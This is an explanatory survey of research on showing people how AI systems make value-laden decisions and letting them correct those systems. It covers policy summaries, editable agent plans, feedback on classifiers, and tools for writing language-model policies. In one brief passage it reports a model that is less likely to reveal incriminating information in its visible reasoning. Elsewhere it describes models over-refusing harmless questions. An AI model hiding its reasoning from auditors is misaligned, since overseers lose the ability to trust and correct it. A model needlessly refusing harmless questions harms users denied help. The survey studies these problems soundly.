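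I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where a is an action the agent could take, and Q(s, a) is the total future score the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. Importance is therefore the gap between the best action and the worst.

Suppose an automated delivery van loses one point for every minute a delivery takes. At a junction in town, its expected score is −20 if it turns left and −21 if it goes straight on, so the importance, which is the difference between the two scores, is 1. Just before a motorway exit, its expected score is −20 if it takes the exit and −45 if it misses it, so the importance is 25. A summary with room for one clip will show the exit.

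Suppose one of the streets at the junction passes a school just as the children are leaving. Many people would consider this the more important choice, but the van's score counts only minutes, so the summary leaves the junction out. HIGHLIGHTS selects moments using the agent's own estimates, so it tends to omit those that would reveal a value missing from the agent's objective.

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on a version of Pac-Man. It simulated 50 games and kept five 40-step clips around the most important moments. They trained three agents for different lengths of time, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched pairs of summaries and chose which agent should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the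 start of the agent's play. (If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.4 would raise this to about 78%.) The advantage over random clips was clear only when people compared the middle agent with the best one. Clips from the start were especially misleading in comparisons of the worst agent with the best, apparently because the best one took more risks early on.

The five most important moments can all look alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment, with 48 people, this version helped participants tell the two weakest agents apart. Random clips did worse than either version of HIGHLIGHTS.

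People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the comparison where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, people felt no more confident with it. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it has left out. They note that an agent with poor estimates may fail to recognise important moments, and that the summary doesn't show how often each situation occurs. Everyone in these experiments agreed that a higher score was better, so the results show that summaries help people judge an agent's skill, but they don't show whether summaries help people notice what it values.

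### Newer tests of these summaries

Two agents that behave alike at the most important moments can look the same in HIGHLIGHTS even if they differ greatly elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore proposes showing the situations in which two agents disagree. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested a related idea with 280 people, who corrected an agent's moves in a simple game over five rounds. After each round, the software offered a new policy that might be better or worse than the old one. One group saw the two policies play side by side on the board where they had just corrected the agent. Another group saw the policies play on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

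When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the most different board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the corrected board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The corrected board was better for the narrower purpose of showing when the new policy improved play on that particular board. People recognised this 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for those who saw the most different board. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had been shown (4.98 and 4.90 out of 7), so asking users whether they liked a preview would have missed a large difference in how well it worked.

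But the researchers could find the board where the scores differed most only because they had fixed the correct score for every move. A system that is still learning someone's values has no such scores. It could use its current guess at those values, but that guess may contain the same error the preview is meant to reveal. Otherwise, it would have to look for cases where the two policies make different decisions.

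Another approach is to describe the behaviour in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a language model written records of 50 runs by an agent and prompted it to summarise the policy. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when people had to pick out the agent that a summary described, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video. For one of the three agents, text made people more confident without making them reliably more accurate. Experts agreed with most of the summaries' statements, but all of them rejected a statement that one agent frequently checked for walls. A text summary can also present a pattern in the agent's behaviour as the reason for it, whereas viewers of a video have to infer reasons themselves. Some participants liked the text for giving reasons,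 although the language model had been given only records of the agent's behaviour.

Summaries are harder to get right when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately may misrepresent what they do jointly. Suppose two vans share a city. On 40% of days van 1 goes north and van 2 south, on 30% van 1 goes south and van 2 north, and on 30% van 1 goes south and van 2 east. South is the most common destination for each van, so separate summaries would show both going south, which never happens on the same day.

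Results may also depend heavily on the task. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), 39 people learned policies from demonstrations and did much better on a taxi task than on a delivery task.

### Plans that people can edit

Agents built on language models can write down what they intend to do before they do it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 systems for coding, web browsing, research and similar work, and identified six recurring interface features. One feature shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions in sequence, and some systems let users edit the plan before the agent carries it out. Cocoa, a system for scientific research, also lets users assign each step to the agent or to themselves. Other interfaces let users set rules for when the agent must ask for approval,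 or let them correct what it has stored about their preferences.

Suppose an agent at the food service proposes this plan for a carload of bread:

1. List the pantries within twenty minutes of the shop.
2. Phone them in order of distance.
3. Book a driver for the first one that accepts.

This shows that the agent puts distance first, treats twenty minutes as an absolute limit, and doesn't consider need. A dispatcher could change the limit to thirty minutes or tell the agent to phone the pantries in the poorest areas first.

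The plan leaves out the alternatives the agent rejected and its reasons for choosing twenty minutes. It also doesn't show how the agent would weigh distance against need, or what it would do if every pantry refused. If the agent's list of pantries is out of date, the plan won't show that either. Editing the plan determines what happens to this bread, but may not change the plan for the next donation. The plan previews only one case, so a dispatcher who wants to know the agent's general policy would have to compare its plans for many different donations.

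Feng and colleagues point out that too little detail makes oversight useless and too much overwhelms people. A plan could include the step "Find a suitable pantry", which would conceal every value assumption in the example. Their study catalogued interfaces and did not test whether editing plans led to better decisions. They also caution that visible reasoning helps only if it faithfully reflects the process behind the agent's actions. Even in the newest models, visible reasoning is an imperfect guide to that process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and calls for auditing methods beyond reading that reasoning.

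### Which cases people get to see

Every preview shows only a selection of cases, and the way they are chosen can leave out those in which a value assumption matters. Random selection gives a fair picture of ordinary behaviour but is poor at finding rare problems. If an assumption changes the decision in 2% of cases, a random sample of twenty has about a 67% chance of including none of them (0.98²⁰). A sample needs 149 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one, which is more than most people will look at.

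Selecting for importance finds rare cases more efficiently, but someone has to define importance. HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own estimates. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) lets the user define it for models that predict measurements over time, such as a patient's blood pressure. One of its formulas scores a stretch of data higher the more steeply it rises or falls, with a separate weight for each direction. A clinician more worried about falling blood pressure can raise that weight and see more such cases. The software also selects for variety and can add some cases of middling importance. This seems better for exposing value assumptions, because the person checking the model can apply a standard that the model doesn't use. But they can ask only for the kinds of case they already suspect are important.

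Choosing cases where two policies disagree requires less foresight. If the food service compared a nearest-first rule with a need-weighted one, staff could look only at the donations that the rules would send to different pantries. This would show them what they are choosing between, but it would make the choice seem to matter more than it does unless the software also displayed how many donations the rules agreed on.

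Since each rule has a different weakness, a preview could combine some random cases to show what usually happens, some cases where the policies disagree, and some that users pick themselves. Solomon and colleagues suggest a smaller combination, in which people see both the case they corrected and the one where the policies differ most. Labeling each case with why it was selected would also help people avoid mistaking an extreme example for a typical one. Some tools for language models draw a map of cases so that users can look for gaps.

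An assumption that all the available policies share, such as ignoring how fast a pantry can hand out food, is harder to find. It will never cause the policies' decisions to differ, and a user of the What-If Tool couldn't test it by editing a case if the data had no corresponding feature.

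## How does a user's correction change the system, and when does it go wrong?

A dispatcher who previews a food-allocation policy may find that it would send a donation to the wrong pantry. The dispatcher could override that decision, mark it as a mistake so that the model learns from it, change a weight, or write a new rule. Any of these could send this donation to the right pantry, but they have very different effects on donations the dispatcher hasn't looked at.

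### How far one correction spreads

In the earlier example, recipient A has a need of 0.8 and a distance of 0.9, while recipient B has a need of 0.3 and a distance of 0.2. With weights of 2 for need and −2 for distance, the system sends the food to B, but suppose the dispatcher thinks A should get it.

An override changes where this food goes and nothing else. If the dispatcher marks A as the right answer instead, the software can adjust the weights to make that choice more probable. A common method adds this amount to each weight:

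step size × (1 − P(A preferred to B)) × (A's value − B's value)

The model currently gives A a 40% chance, and A exceeds B by 0.5 on need and 0.7 on distance. With a step size of 1, the correction changes the weights to about (2.30, −1.58), and A scores slightly higher than B. This also changes how distance trades off against need. One unit of distance used to cancel one unit of need, and now it cancels only 0.69.

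The table shows how many other choices each correction would reverse. It counts only pairs in which one pantry is both needier and farther away, and assumes that need and distance are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are unrelated.

| Correction | Result | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Override the decision | Weights stay at (2, −2) | This one only |
| Mark A as correct and retrain | Weights become (2.30, −1.58) | 12% |
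| Halve the distance weight | Weights become (2, −1) | 21% |
| Add a rule that pantries with need of 0.75 or more always come first | Weights apply only when the rule doesn't decide | 11% |

The new rule and the retraining reverse about the same number of choices, but not all the same ones. Under the rule, food goes to a pantry at the far edge of the city with a need of 0.76 before a pantry next door with a need of 0.74. With the retrained weights, the food would still go to the pantry next door.

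The designer chooses the step size, and the dispatcher probably never sees it. With a step of 0.1, the dispatcher would have to make the same correction ten times before the food stopped going to B. Similarly, one more comparison barely changes a model that has already learned from hundreds. The dispatcher could easily conclude that the system ignores corrections.

Users often correct a language model by adding an instruction to the text that the model processes before every request. The new instruction could affect any later case, and there is no formula for predicting which ones.

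Some models have too many internal features for a person to adjust directly. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a way for people to advise such models. The software explains a decision with a weighted list of features that people can understand, and the user gives feedback on those features. The software then generates artificial examples that represent the advice and retrains the model on them. The advice reaches the model only indirectly, because the features in the explanation are typically not the ones inside the model. If a user tells the system to ignore neighbourhoods, the software retrains the model on examples meant to express that, but the model may still take neighbourhoods into account.

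### Correcting an email sorter

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues at Oregon State University studied what people want to change when they can suggest anything. They gave thirteen students without computer science backgrounds printed emails that software had sorted into folders. The 122 emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them under Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. The students could move an email to another folder and write any advice on the paper.

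One of the two classifiers learned if-then rules, such as putting an email in Resume if it came from a particular colleague. The other, naive Bayes, learned a weight for each word in each folder, added up the weights of the words in an email, and chose the folder with the highest total. The students saw three kinds of explanation:

- the rule that had decided the folder
- up to five words that counted most in favour of the folder, and up to five that counted most against it
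- the earlier email that had done most to produce the decision, usually the most similar one

Nine of the thirteen participants found the rules easiest to understand. After seeing explanations based on similar emails, only four could correctly predict where the system would put a new email. The words that counted against a folder also confused participants.

The students made 331 suggestions. Just over half were to add or remove words that the classifier considered, and another 12% were to change how much a word counted. The rest included recognising web addresses, treating a first and last name as a unit, and filing a reply with the message it answered. The researchers estimated that the two classifiers could use about 27% of the suggestions without major changes, and another 24% if given common-sense knowledge about which words belong together. A system that accepts only relabelled emails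 would have discarded the reasons behind these corrections.

Some corrections addressed problems the classifier didn't have. One student objected that the only keyword in an explanation was "points", but the classifier had used all the words in the emails. The explanation displayed only the shared words with the highest weights. Someone reading a summary of an allocation policy could similarly try to correct a value assumption that is in the summary but not in the policy.

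The students also disagreed with the owner of the emails, who had originally filed them. When they moved an email out of the folder the software had chosen, they usually matched the owner's choice, but their final choices matched it only 71% to 72% of the time. The study counts the other choices as errors because it defines accuracy as agreement with the owner. That makes sense for somebody's inbox, but in a food service, a volunteer whose correction conflicts with a dispatcher's choice may hold a different view rather than be mistaken.

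### The same advice, used in two ways

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), the group then tested whether the students' advice would make naive Bayes more accurate. They compared two ways of using the advice with a baseline that learned only from the corrected folders. They kept two folders, Personal and Enron News. The classifier trained on 50 emails, got feedback on 11, and was tested on 371 new ones.

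One method turned the advice into constraints. If a student had rejected a word or reduced its weight, the software deleted it from the features. If a student had increased a word's weight, the software tried to keep that weight positive and to make the word a better indicator of the folder than words the student hadn't chosen. On average, these constraints made the classifier less accurate than the baseline, by 5% with advice on keyword explanations and about 3% with advice on similar emails. Students had often named words the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News, and other constraints forced the weights away from values that had worked better.

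The other method, user co-training, used the advice to help label new examples. For each folder, the software kept a list of the words a student had called important. These lists acted as a second classifier, which chose the folder whose list had the most words in common with an email. The software combined this classifier with naive Bayes to sort emails that nobody had labelled, then learned from the ones it had classified most confidently. This raised accuracy for 11 of the 13 students who had commented on keywords, and for 7 of the 12 who had commented on similar emails. Only the improvement from keyword advice was statistically reliable. It was largest where the baseline had done badly.

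The students' advice was the same in both experiments, so the difference in results came from how the software applied it. A user who sees accuracy fall after giving advice therefore can't tell whether the advice was bad or the software applied it badly. Both experiments used one person's email and very little feedback, and the researchers warn against concluding that co-training is always better.

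Kulesza and colleagues (2015) developed explanatory debugging, in which people correct a system through its explanations. Their prototype, EluciDebug, lets people add and remove the words that a text classifier uses and adjust the weights it has learned. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) reports that the explanations helped people understand the classifier better and improve it more effectively, but that changing features did not always produce the most accurate classifier. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports that other studies of feature-level corrections also have mixed results on accuracy. It adds that people who correct features can usually match the results of labelling examples in fewer actions, and may end up with a model closer to their own needs.

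Even deleting a feature can leave its influence in place. If a food service removed neighbourhood income from its model but kept the poverty rate, its decisions would still partly follow income. In naive Bayes, the poverty rate would keep its old weight, because the classifier estimates each feature's weight separately. A model that fits all its weights together would probably shift some of the income weight onto the poverty rate when retrained.

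### Fixing what is on the screen

Each correction responds to something the user has just seen, which may not be typical. Wu and colleagues tested whether a series of such corrections improves a model overall. They asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each person's model learned from 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. The software showed 56 of these one at a time, with examples of their use, and the person decided whether to keep each one.

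For every word, the participants also saw the F1 score the model would get on another 100 reviews with and without that word. The F1 score combines how often the model is right when it calls a review positive with the share of positive reviews it finds. A perfect score is 1. The researchers held back 2,500 more reviews to check whether any improvement carried over to them.

The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to give participants feedback, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the hidden reviews. With only 100 reviews, a change in a few can noticeably move the score, so some words looked useful or harmful by chance. Keeping or deleting those words on that basis raised the visible score without improving the model.

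The drop in performance on the hidden reviews was too small and variable to rule out chance, so this experiment is better evidence that the corrections didn't help than that they did harm. Even among people who ended up with a better model, performance went up and down along the way. Participants also relied much more on how positive or negative a word sounded to them than on the scores, and though they may have had good reasons, this didn't improve the model.

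The researchers then simulated users making such decisions in 97,200 runs, with different datasets, classifiers and ways of choosing features. Again, the corrections had no overall benefit. They helped slightly when the model had only 500 examples for training and tuning, and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. One simulated user worked through the worst mistakes, changing features until the model classified each document correctly. Wu and colleagues had expected this strategy to do the most damage, but it did not differ significantly from the others.

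These results may not carry over to an allocation policy with eight factors. A person can consider eight factors together, but not thousands of words, and changing one of the eight would have a larger effect. More importantly, the experiment measures success by how well a model reproduces existing labels. Someone who deletes a feature because it seems unfair may accept lower accuracy. If the labels are past decisions by dispatchers who favoured convenient pantries, the user may want a correction that makes the model match those decisions less closely.

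Local corrections can still work against the user's own values. The dispatcher who retrained the model to send food to A reversed 12% of similar choices without seeing them. If some of those now look wrong, the next correction will push the weights back, and the model may swing between two exchange rates without the dispatcher deciding which is right. Wu and colleagues recommend showing people how the model behaves overall before asking them to change it. They also suggest directing people towards tasks that draw on subject knowledge and ethical judgement, such as checking the training data and analysing errors, rather than fine adjustments to features.

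### Counting the same evidence twice

A different problem arises when the system shows its estimate before asking for the user's opinion. The user may take the estimate into account, but the software may treat the reply as independent of it.

A system can become overconfident if it treats a user's reply as new evidence when the user is only repeating the system's own estimate. Suppose a system has estimated from a person's choices that there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the poverty rate matters to them. It shows them this figure and asks how likely they think it is. If the person has nothing to add and repeats 80%, software that treats the reply as new evidence multiplies the two sets of odds and gets 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If the system then shows the person 94% and they repeat that too, the odds become 16 × 16 = 256 to 1, which is above 99%.

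Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose estimating what the user knew beyond the figure on the screen. If the system showed a probability m and the user replied f, the user's own contribution is

[f / (1 − f)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

If the system displays 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the user replies 90% (9 to 1), the reply contributes a factor of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Multiplying the original odds by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, the 90% the user stated.

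| Reply after seeing 80% | Result if the software treats it as independent | Result after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

The top row shows the most serious error. The user thinks the estimate is too high and lowers it to 60%, but the uncorrected system raises it to 86%.

Daee and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted star ratings from the words in Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the machine's estimates for the other. The researchers analysed data from 45 of the 48 participants.

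For the 22 people who saw the machine's estimates, the average squared error on new reviews fell from 1.835 to 1.744 when the model treated their answers as independent, even though this counted some evidence twice. Correcting for the double counting lowered the error to 1.705, increasing the benefit of the feedback by about two-fifths. This correction improved the predictions for all 22 people.

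The correction assumes that people combine the displayed figure with their own knowledge as probability theory prescribes. If the figure is 80% and someone ignores it and answers 80% from independent knowledge, the correct combined result is 94%, but the software would treat the answer as adding nothing. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't considered the estimates much, yet the correction helped them too. They may have been influenced without noticing. Or the correction may have helped because it takes the user's answer as final, whereas the uncorrected method mixes it with the machine's estimate.

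Double counting can also happen when the system displays no estimate. Daee and colleagues note that if people adjust a model's settings after seeing its results on a set of test cases, those cases in effect become training data. This would apply to somebody who moves a loan threshold until the outcomes for fifty applicants look fair. The threshold may fit those applicants much better than the next fifty.

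### Being drawn towards the model's answer

Double counting is a fault in how the software uses a reply. Seeing the machine's answer can also change the reply itself, an effect called anchoring. In the keyword study, the ratings of people who saw the machine's estimates correlated more closely with those estimates than the ratings of people who didn't (0.46 against 0.33). For example, the machine gave "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant. People who saw this estimate put the chance at 36% on average, and people who didn't put it at 52%. This difference was one of the largest among the keywords. The sliders also started at zero for the group that didn't see the estimates, which may have influenced their ratings.

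Ghai and colleagues compared three versions of active learning, where the software chooses which cases to ask about: one that only asked for a label, one that also showed the model's prediction, and one that explained the prediction as well. The explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and let them give richer feedback than a label. But the explanations tended to anchor people's judgements to the model's, and took more mental effort. How people responded depended partly on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI, and how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

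Seeing the model's answer can help as well as harm. Ghai and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled cases more accurately when they could confirm or reject a prediction. According to Wu and colleagues, a study by Stumpf and others found that detailed explanations led people to rely too much on the system, while a lack of explanation made them overconfident in their own judgement.

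When a question has a factual answer, anchoring on a good model's prediction can make people more accurate. But when the question is about values, the prediction is a guess about what the person will say, so it is no better a guide to the answer than the person's own judgement. Anchoring is also likely to be strongest on close calls, where people in the kidney studies were least consistent. Active learning tends to select such cases, and Ghai and colleagues report that people found it harder to give correct labels as the model improved and the selected cases became more uncertain.

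The system could ask for the person's answer before showing the model's prediction, so that the prediction can't influence that first answer. The person could still revise their answer afterwards, and the system could store both versions. Any reason they give for the revision could help distinguish persuasion from learning. This would take more time, so a designer might do it only for a sample of cases and compare those answers with the rest.

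### When training changes the user's rule

A person can also write a rule first and let the software improve it. Suppose somebody running a delivery service writes: "If any pantry has waited at least four weeks, go to the one that has waited longest. Otherwise go to the nearest." The software can translate this rule into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. It can then use reinforcement learning, which tries actions and adjusts the rule to favour those that earn a higher score.

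To make the tree adjustable, the software can replace each sharp question with a gradual one. The chance of following the "long wait" branch might be

1 / (1 + e^−(weeks − 4))

A pantry that has waited six weeks now has an 88% chance of triggering that branch. Training can change the threshold of 4 because it is an ordinary number in the formula. If the score counts only completed deliveries, long trips reduce it, and training might raise the threshold to 9. The same pantry would then have about a 5% chance of triggering the branch. The tree would keep the same shape and questions, but it would mostly stop doing what its author asked.

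This procedure does not notify the author of the change. They could reread the tree and notice the 9, but only if they know that training might have altered it. A change to the actions at the ends of the branches could be harder to spot, particularly in a large tree.

The corrections to the email sorter raised a milder form of the same issue. When a student rejected a word, the software always removed it, making this a hard constraint. Instructions to increase a word's weight were soft constraints, which the classifier took into account but didn't have to satisfy. Stumpf and colleagues found it very difficult to decide how strict to make them. Strict constraints enforce bad advice as well as good advice, but loose ones may have almost no effect. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model involves a similar compromise. It limits how far training can move the model but doesn't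 show in which direction the model has moved.

A designer could freeze the parts of a rule that its author considers non-negotiable and require approval before training changes anything else. The software could also keep the original rule and list the past deliveries that the original and trained versions would handle differently. For each one, the author would need to see what the trained version gained by departing from the original. It might have skipped a pantry that was closed that day, an exception the author would probably accept. If it skipped the pantry only because the trip was long, the score is missing something the author cares about. Restoring the threshold to four weeks would then fix the rule only until the next round of training.

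## How do people write and test policies for language models?

Whoever wrote the delivery rule could reread the decision tree and notice that training had changed a 4 to a 9. Rereading a chatbot's plain-language rule would not reveal a similar problem, because the model can apply the rule in a way its author never intended while the wording stays the same.

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that if a user asks a medical question, the model should suggest expert medical advice instead. The rule's writer may have been thinking of people who want advice, such as someone wondering whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug. The model may also turn away a student who asks how vaccines work. Both readings of "medical question" are fair, but they assume different values. The broad reading withholds harmless information from many people to protect a few,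 and the rule's writer never decided that this was worth it.

Developers use written policies to train models in several ways. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a guide for the company's researchers and red-teamers (people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour) when they work on training from human feedback. OpenAI's models also learn from the text directly. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and these judgements supply the reward during training. Depending on the method, an annotator, a judging model or the chatbot itself may have to interpret the policy, for example by deciding what counts as a medical question.

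### From examples to rules

People who write such policies at Apple told Lam and colleagues that much of the work happens in shared documents and slide decks, often around a few difficult examples. Policy Projector, the open-source tool that Lam and colleagues built there, shows designers which cases a rule applies to. In the main demonstration, a language model summarises emails and text messages, and the designer wants to control how it handles violence:

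1. The designer loads a set of cases, each with an input and the model's output. In one, somebody describes a picture of a bloodied woman with a chainsaw and says they want to recreate it. The model's summary mentions the blood and a severed head.
2. The designer defines concepts. "Graphic details", for example, covers explicit, vivid or highly realistic depictions of bodily functions or gore. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each case with the definition, decides whether it matches and gives a reason.
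3. The designer checks the matches, then edits the definition or marks some cases as good examples.
4. The designer writes an if-then rule. Here, if a case contains both violence and graphic details, the model should suppress the graphic details. Other rules can block the output, attach a warning or add something, such as a source.
5. The designer runs the rule on the matching cases and reads the new outputs. The summary now reports only that the sender saw a violent picture and wants to remake the scene.

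This rule assumes that readers should know a message is about violence but don't need the gore. That seems right for a photographer's idea, but less so for a friend's message describing injuries from an attack. A designer who sees both among the matches can decide whether to make an exception.

The map helps designers find cases that no rule covers. The software turns each output into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compresses these lists into two dimensions so that similar outputs appear close together. It places each concept and rule at the median position of the cases it matches. Lam and colleagues describe a fictional designer who notices a cluster of messages about disputed territories that no rule covers. The designer creates a concept for them and asks for similar cases, but some of the ten results are about historical conflicts. The designer wants to cover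 only ongoing conflicts, so they narrow the definition. Someone writing the rule about medical questions could narrow it in the same way after finding the student's question among the matches.

The software arranges cases on the map by the model's outputs, because Lam and colleagues found this usually separated different behaviours best. But refusals cluster together, so a refusal to help with a crime may end up next to an unnecessary refusal to discuss history. By default, the software also moves cases closer together if they share a concept or rule. This makes the map tidier but can hide patterns that nobody has named yet, so Lam and colleagues encourage designers to switch between views.

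Even after a designer defines a concept, the matches depend on how GPT-4o mini interprets words like "vivid". In the demonstration, a different model, Meta's Llama 3, writes the summaries. If a company trained a third model on the same definition, that model might interpret it differently again. The main benefit is that the designer can see from a list of matches how at least one model applies the words.

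### How reliable the matching and steering are

Lam and colleagues tested the matching by having the software search 400 cases for each of ten concepts that policy designers had written in their study. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 30 cases per concept by hand, and the software agreed with these labels 85.8% of the time. It found 99.2% of the cases that the researcher considered matches (its recall), but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged were correct (its precision). False alarms do little harm if a designer reads through the matches, but a rule that ran automatically would be wrong about roughly a third of the messages it blocked or altered.

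The recall figure is probably too high. The software flagged an average of about 12 of the 400 cases for each concept. The samples included most of these but only about 18 of the other 388, so they gave little chance of finding misses. The published averages are consistent with a single miss across all ten samples. If the unchecked cases contained misses at the same rate, there would be about 22 misses across the ten concepts, compared with about 84 correct matches, and the true recall would be around 79%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one miss, but it shows that a designer shouldn't assume a rule catches nearly every case it should.

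Some of the errors may be disagreements about what a concept means. When a second researcher labelled the same cases, the two researchers' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The software's agreement was 0.67 with one researcher and 0.73 with the other. People can reasonably differ over whether a message describes "severe family conditions", so a company that reports a single accuracy figure has chosen whose reading counts as correct.

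The suppress action uses steering, which adjusts the model's internal representations using a handful of examples. This takes about 24 seconds, so the designer can see a rule's effect almost immediately. Lam and colleagues tested it on five kinds of content that the policy designers had wanted to suppress, including name-calling, discrimination and graphic violence. One researcher wrote the training examples by hand, and GPT-4o mini judged the results. The unwanted content appeared in 72% of the original model's summaries and in 31% after training on five examples.

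That is a large reduction, but a rule that fails in nearly a third of cases isn't much protection. Steering can also change more than the designer intended. The original summary of one message reported that the sender was insulting a group of people and calling them losers. After training on one example, the model wrote "You guys are losers", which states the insult directly instead of reporting it. In another case, the original summary gave reasons why the Falkland Islands belong to Argentina. After three examples, the summary mentioned only the United Kingdom's claim, and after five, only Argentina's. The three-example version would mislead a reader about what the message said, although the designer had only asked for less bias. Lam and colleagues say this kind of steering is not ready for use in products.

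### What twelve policy designers found

Twelve people who worked on AI safety and policy at Apple tried Policy Projector for an hour each. Most had worked on policies for generative AI for less than a year. They first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a list of harm categories that they all knew from work, then explored a map of 400 messages written by red-teamers. Four found no gaps when they had only the list, but all twelve found some using the map. Everyone used the map second, so the extra time to think may explain some of the improvement. Eleven said the tool helped them write policies, though Lam and colleagues warn that participants may have been excited to have any tool for the job.

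The rules participants wrote are more informative than the ratings. Participants wrote 24 rules and 31 new concepts, which covered 28 distinct ideas. One participant realised that blocking violent messages could put people in danger, because someone who receives a threat needs to know about it, and wrote a rule that would show a warning instead. The same participant wanted to block obscenities only on children's devices, and another wanted to allow mentions of death as long as they weren't graphic. Participants also noticed that the model guessed people's genders wrongly and repeated hurtful names in its summaries.

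Four rules were meant to keep the model out of controversy or stop it from appearing biased. These rules serve the company at least as much as the user, and their interests can conflict. A user may want to know exactly how offensive a colleague's message was, while the company may not want its software to repeat the words. Someone reading such a rule would see that it blocks something, but not necessarily whom it benefits.

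The version that participants used could join conditions only with "and", which made some rules much narrower than their titles. The rule about threats applied only if a message contained violent content, graphic violence, violence between people and a threat, although its author had wanted any one of the three kinds of violence to be enough. A message such as "I know where you live" might not have triggered it. Similarly, a rule called "Ensure neutrality around the topic of Israel/Palestine" blocked a summary only if the message also contained hate speech, discrimination, obscenities and graphic violence. Lam and colleagues later added "or" and "not".

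Two participants each created a concept called "bullying". One defined it as abusive content meant to make somebody feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health. News of a relative's illness would fit only the second definition. In a meeting, the two could easily have agreed to a rule against bullying without realising that they disagreed about what it covered.

The software can also suggest missing concepts, which one participant said helped the team "see our own blindspots". Lam and colleagues tested this by hiding eight of eighteen categories of harm and counting how many the software rediscovered. It recovered 40% of them in a single run and 72.5% over three. It repeatedly missed "adult content" and "conspiracy theories and misinformation", possibly because the researchers' prompt asked for potential harms and these seemed less obviously harmful than violence.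 A designer who relied on the suggestions would adopt the same assumptions about what counts as harm.

### Drafting rules with mental-health and legal experts

The Apple participants worked alone on a general policy, but some rules need specialist knowledge and agreement between several people. Feng and colleagues watched nine mental-health clinicians help write rules for OpenAI's models in early 2024. Over 15 weeks, OpenAI and its research partners held 19 online workshops on how a model should respond to people who ask about their mental health. The clinicians sorted example questions into categories, argued about when to combine or split the categories, and then drafted and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

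A spreadsheet can record that most of the group supports a rule, but it can't show how the rule changes the model's replies. The clinicians looked for quick ways to try their ideas on realistic conversations. This is the same interactive loop as before, except that people edit a sentence instead of painting pixels. If someone changes "recommend professional help" to "ask whether the person already has professional help", the group needs to see the replies before and after the edit to know whether it helped.

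Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad, a tool that lets a small group write a policy together in a shared document. Each member also has a private panel for talking to a model that follows the current draft, where they can test an idea before defending it to colleagues. They can copy revealing replies into the document for the group to discuss. They can also extend the example conversations by a few turns, which seems important in mental health because a model that replies well at first may reply badly by the fifth turn.

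Twenty-two experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, tried PolicyPad in eight groups. Feng and colleagues found that it improved collaboration and that groups wrote more novel policies with it than with a simpler tool. The researchers measured novelty against existing documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. The novel policies included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert, and rules about collecting essential information early in a conversation. For example, a legal chatbot might have to ask where somebody lives before telling them what notice a landlord must give.

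The experts' new rules add something the companies had left out, but they aren't necessarily better. A rule that makes a model ask three questions before giving advice could make the advice safer, or it could drive away a distressed person who wanted an immediate answer. To find out, someone would have to compare replies with and without the rule, preferably using judges who didn't know which replies followed it.

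The choice of experts also matters. In the workshops with OpenAI, experts needed at least two years of client-facing work and an advanced degree, either completed or in progress. This excludes most clients. Clinicians know a great deal about what happens to people in crisis, but a patient might object sooner than a clinician would to a chatbot that keeps referring them to services they can't afford. The food pantries' clients were similarly absent from WeBuildAI, and in both cases professionals spoke for the clients.

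### Turning complaints and disputed cases into rules

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a reply than to write a good rule. ConstitutionMaker, which Feng and colleagues discuss, lets a user criticise a chatbot's response and turns the criticism into a principle for later responses. It is meant for people who want to personalise a chatbot, but PolicyPad includes a version of this feature for groups.

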